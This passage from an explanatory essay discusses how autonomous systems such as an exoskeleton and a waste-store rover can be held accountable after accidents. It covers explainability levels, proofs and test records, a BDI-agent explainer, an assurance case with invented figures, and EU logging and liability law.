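3. The user can ask for a brief explanation of what the system has just done.
4. The user can ask what it would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains itself continuously and adapts its explanations to the user.

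The groups need separate scales because what helps one may be useless to another. An exoskeleton with an excellent recorder could score well on the investigators' scale even if its wearer has no idea why his arm has stopped moving. Investigators need the events that led up to an accident and, ideally, the robot's internal decisions, and lawyers must be able to interpret the investigators' findings.

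The standard's yes-or-no requirements make it easy to apply, but they are better for checking whether a robot can give explanations than whether those explanations are true. A robot that always answered "I detected an obstacle" would appear to reach level 3 unless someone checked its answers against its logs.

### Proofs and trial records as evidence

Suppose the suit's engineers had proved that its arms always follow the wearer's movements as long as it has power and its muscle sensors work. (Nobody has published such a proof.) If a box then falls on the wearer, the proof narrows the search for a cause:

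- If the suit had lost power, as in the staged accident, an assumption was broken.
- If the power and sensors were working but the arms froze, the suit did not match the model in the proof, or the proof contained an error.
- If the arms followed the wearer's movements and the box slipped anyway, the specification left out something that mattered, such as grip.

Investigators cannot learn from the proof which of these happened, because it contains no record of the day. They need a log of whether each of the proof's assumptions was true at the time. The two monitoring recommendations from the staged accident, a heartbeat signal for power and an alarm for failed muscle sensors, cover exactly the two assumptions of this imaginary proof.

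Listing assumptions also gives a manufacturer an excuse. It could say that its theorem is true and that somebody else is to blame because the accident happened outside the theorem's conditions. But the manufacturer chose those conditions. For example, batteries run down, so it needs to justify a design that is safe only while the power is on. Paul could make that argument without understanding the proof, but only if someone gave him the assumptions in plain language.

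Records of trials are easier for him to use. He could watch a video of the suit's tests and ask why nobody had cut the power during a lift. But he would see only the scenarios the developer had chosen and was willing to show him. A record of a failure may also leave its cause unexplained. The Atlanta video showed a driverless car passing a school bus, but no viewer could have told from it that the software had misclassified a waiting car.

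### Can a BDI agent provide both?

Supporters of BDI agents argue that one program can offer both a proof and an understandable account. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design along these lines. Its example is a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste and must keep its distance from the steel drums. All the system's information reaches a central unit, where a BDI agent makes the decisions and a second program, the Explainer, answers questions.

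If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the Explainer finds the belief that changed the plan and reports that the sensors indicated an obstacle on the way to B. If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X, the Explainer has the agent try out the instruction without moving and reports that X is too close to a drum.

Such a dry run is a small case study, since it tests one instruction in one situation. The model checker AJPF can examine the same program for every combination of beliefs in its model. Having both is better than having either alone, because the inspector can try a few waypoints herself and rely on the proof for the rest.

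This advantage covers only the agent's decisions. If the obstacle was a shadow, the Explainer's answer gives the agent's reasons correctly but is wrong about the store. The proof has the same limit, as did the theorems about the verified consequence engine, which took the engine's predictions as given. Luckcuck and colleagues would confine neural networks to tasks such as recognising objects, so the parts that are hardest to inspect would supply the beliefs on which everything else depends. They suggest that the rover attach a picture of the supposed obstacle so that the operator can check whether it is real.

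The researchers had not built the system, and they acknowledge that two of the existing BDI explainers work through debugging tools and may suit programmers better than other people. Two studies of people's preferences among explanations had only 30 and 38 participants.

Even so, the Explainer would work from the stored beliefs and plans that led to the action, which is an advantage over asking a language model to explain itself. Salvini and colleagues warn that a black-box system's explanation after the fact may not be faithful to how it made the decision. For an agent that learns, the store also has to include the rules in force at the time. Costantini (2020) argues in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* that verification before deployment is not enough for agents that change, and proposes that they also check themselves while running. After an accident,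 investigators would need to know whether the agent had changed since the engineers verified it.

### An assurance case for the rover

An assurance case sets out how separate pieces of evidence support a claim about a system in a stated use. It is a structured argument that other people can examine step by step. Here is a small one for the rover, with invented figures:

| Step | Statement | Support |
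|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The rover never comes within 1 m of a drum | Steps 1 to 3 |
| 1 | It chooses only routes that it believes stay at least 1.3 m from every drum | Model checking of its program |
| 2 | Its estimate of its position is never wrong by more than 0.2 m, and it never strays more than 0.1 m from its route | 300 patrols measured by external cameras, with no larger error |
| 3 | Every drum is where the map places it | Staff update the map whenever they move a drum |

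The argument is a subtraction: 1.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.0. Neither the proof nor the patrols would be enough alone, because the proof does not establish where the rover really is and the patrols tested only some arrangements of drums. Together they also cover new arrangements, provided the errors in step 2 do not depend on where the drums are.

Setting out the argument also shows where it is weakest. By the 3/n rule, 300 patrols without a larger error do not justify the word "never". They show, with 95% confidence, that such errors occur on at most 1% of patrols. At that rate, a rover making three patrols a day could exceed the limits in step 2 about once a month. Step 3 relies on people remembering to update a map.

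After a collision, investigators can use the same table as a guide to whom to question. The software team answers for step 1, whoever supplied and tested the navigation system for step 2, and the site's managers for step 3. Whoever approved the case has to explain why.

The best-known criticism of assurance cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, whereas safety analysis should look for ways it could be dangerous. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 is an example. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. It had a safety case, but a British inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had treated it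 as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

Defenders reply that the argument should include reasons to doubt it. In Assurance 2.0, an approach by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whoever writes the argument records "defeaters", reasons why a step might be false, and answers each one. For step 2, one defeater is that the cameras measured the rover only in good light. A separate team can look for more defeaters. This helps only if that team does its work, and Haddon-Cave also criticised the Nimrod's independent adviser for approving the safety case without proper scrutiny.

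Critics also object that little evidence shows assurance cases make systems safer than checklists or prescriptive standards. Supporters can answer that few controlled comparisons have tested the alternatives either, and that a checklist written for older machines may omit the new hazards of autonomy. These are reasons to try assurance cases, but they don't show that assurance cases work. The rover's case is useful mainly because a sceptic can see which step of the argument to challenge, and a case of several hundred pages may lose that advantage.

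### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains explicit duties to keep logs and documents, but the main ones do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the duties for "high-risk" systems. A table from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists technical documentation and automatic logging among them:

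| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 12 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists particular items to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, including the time of each use and the people who checked the result. It does not explicitly require other systems to record the options the agent considered or its reasons for choosing one, though Cranefield and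 Oren think an accountable agent should keep such a record. A manufacturer could probably comply with a log that, like the exoskeleton's, leaves the central dispute unresolved.

Article 12 will not cover many of the agents people use. An airline's booking agent, for example, does not fit any of the areas in FEDIL's table, so the article may not require the airline to record whether a customer confirmed a cancellation.

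Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must also prepare technical documentation before selling it, including signed and dated test reports. The Act does not require a formal proof. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years, but the minimum for logs is generally six months. Someone who seeks an explanation a year after an accident could therefore find that the logs have been deleted, even though the test reports are still available.

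The EU's Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, only partly closes this gap. It treats software as a product and generally gives an injured person three years to sue. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and, if the manufacturer refuses, can presume that the product was defective. But the manufacturer must disclose only evidence at its disposal, so the presumption may help little if it has already lawfully deleted the log.
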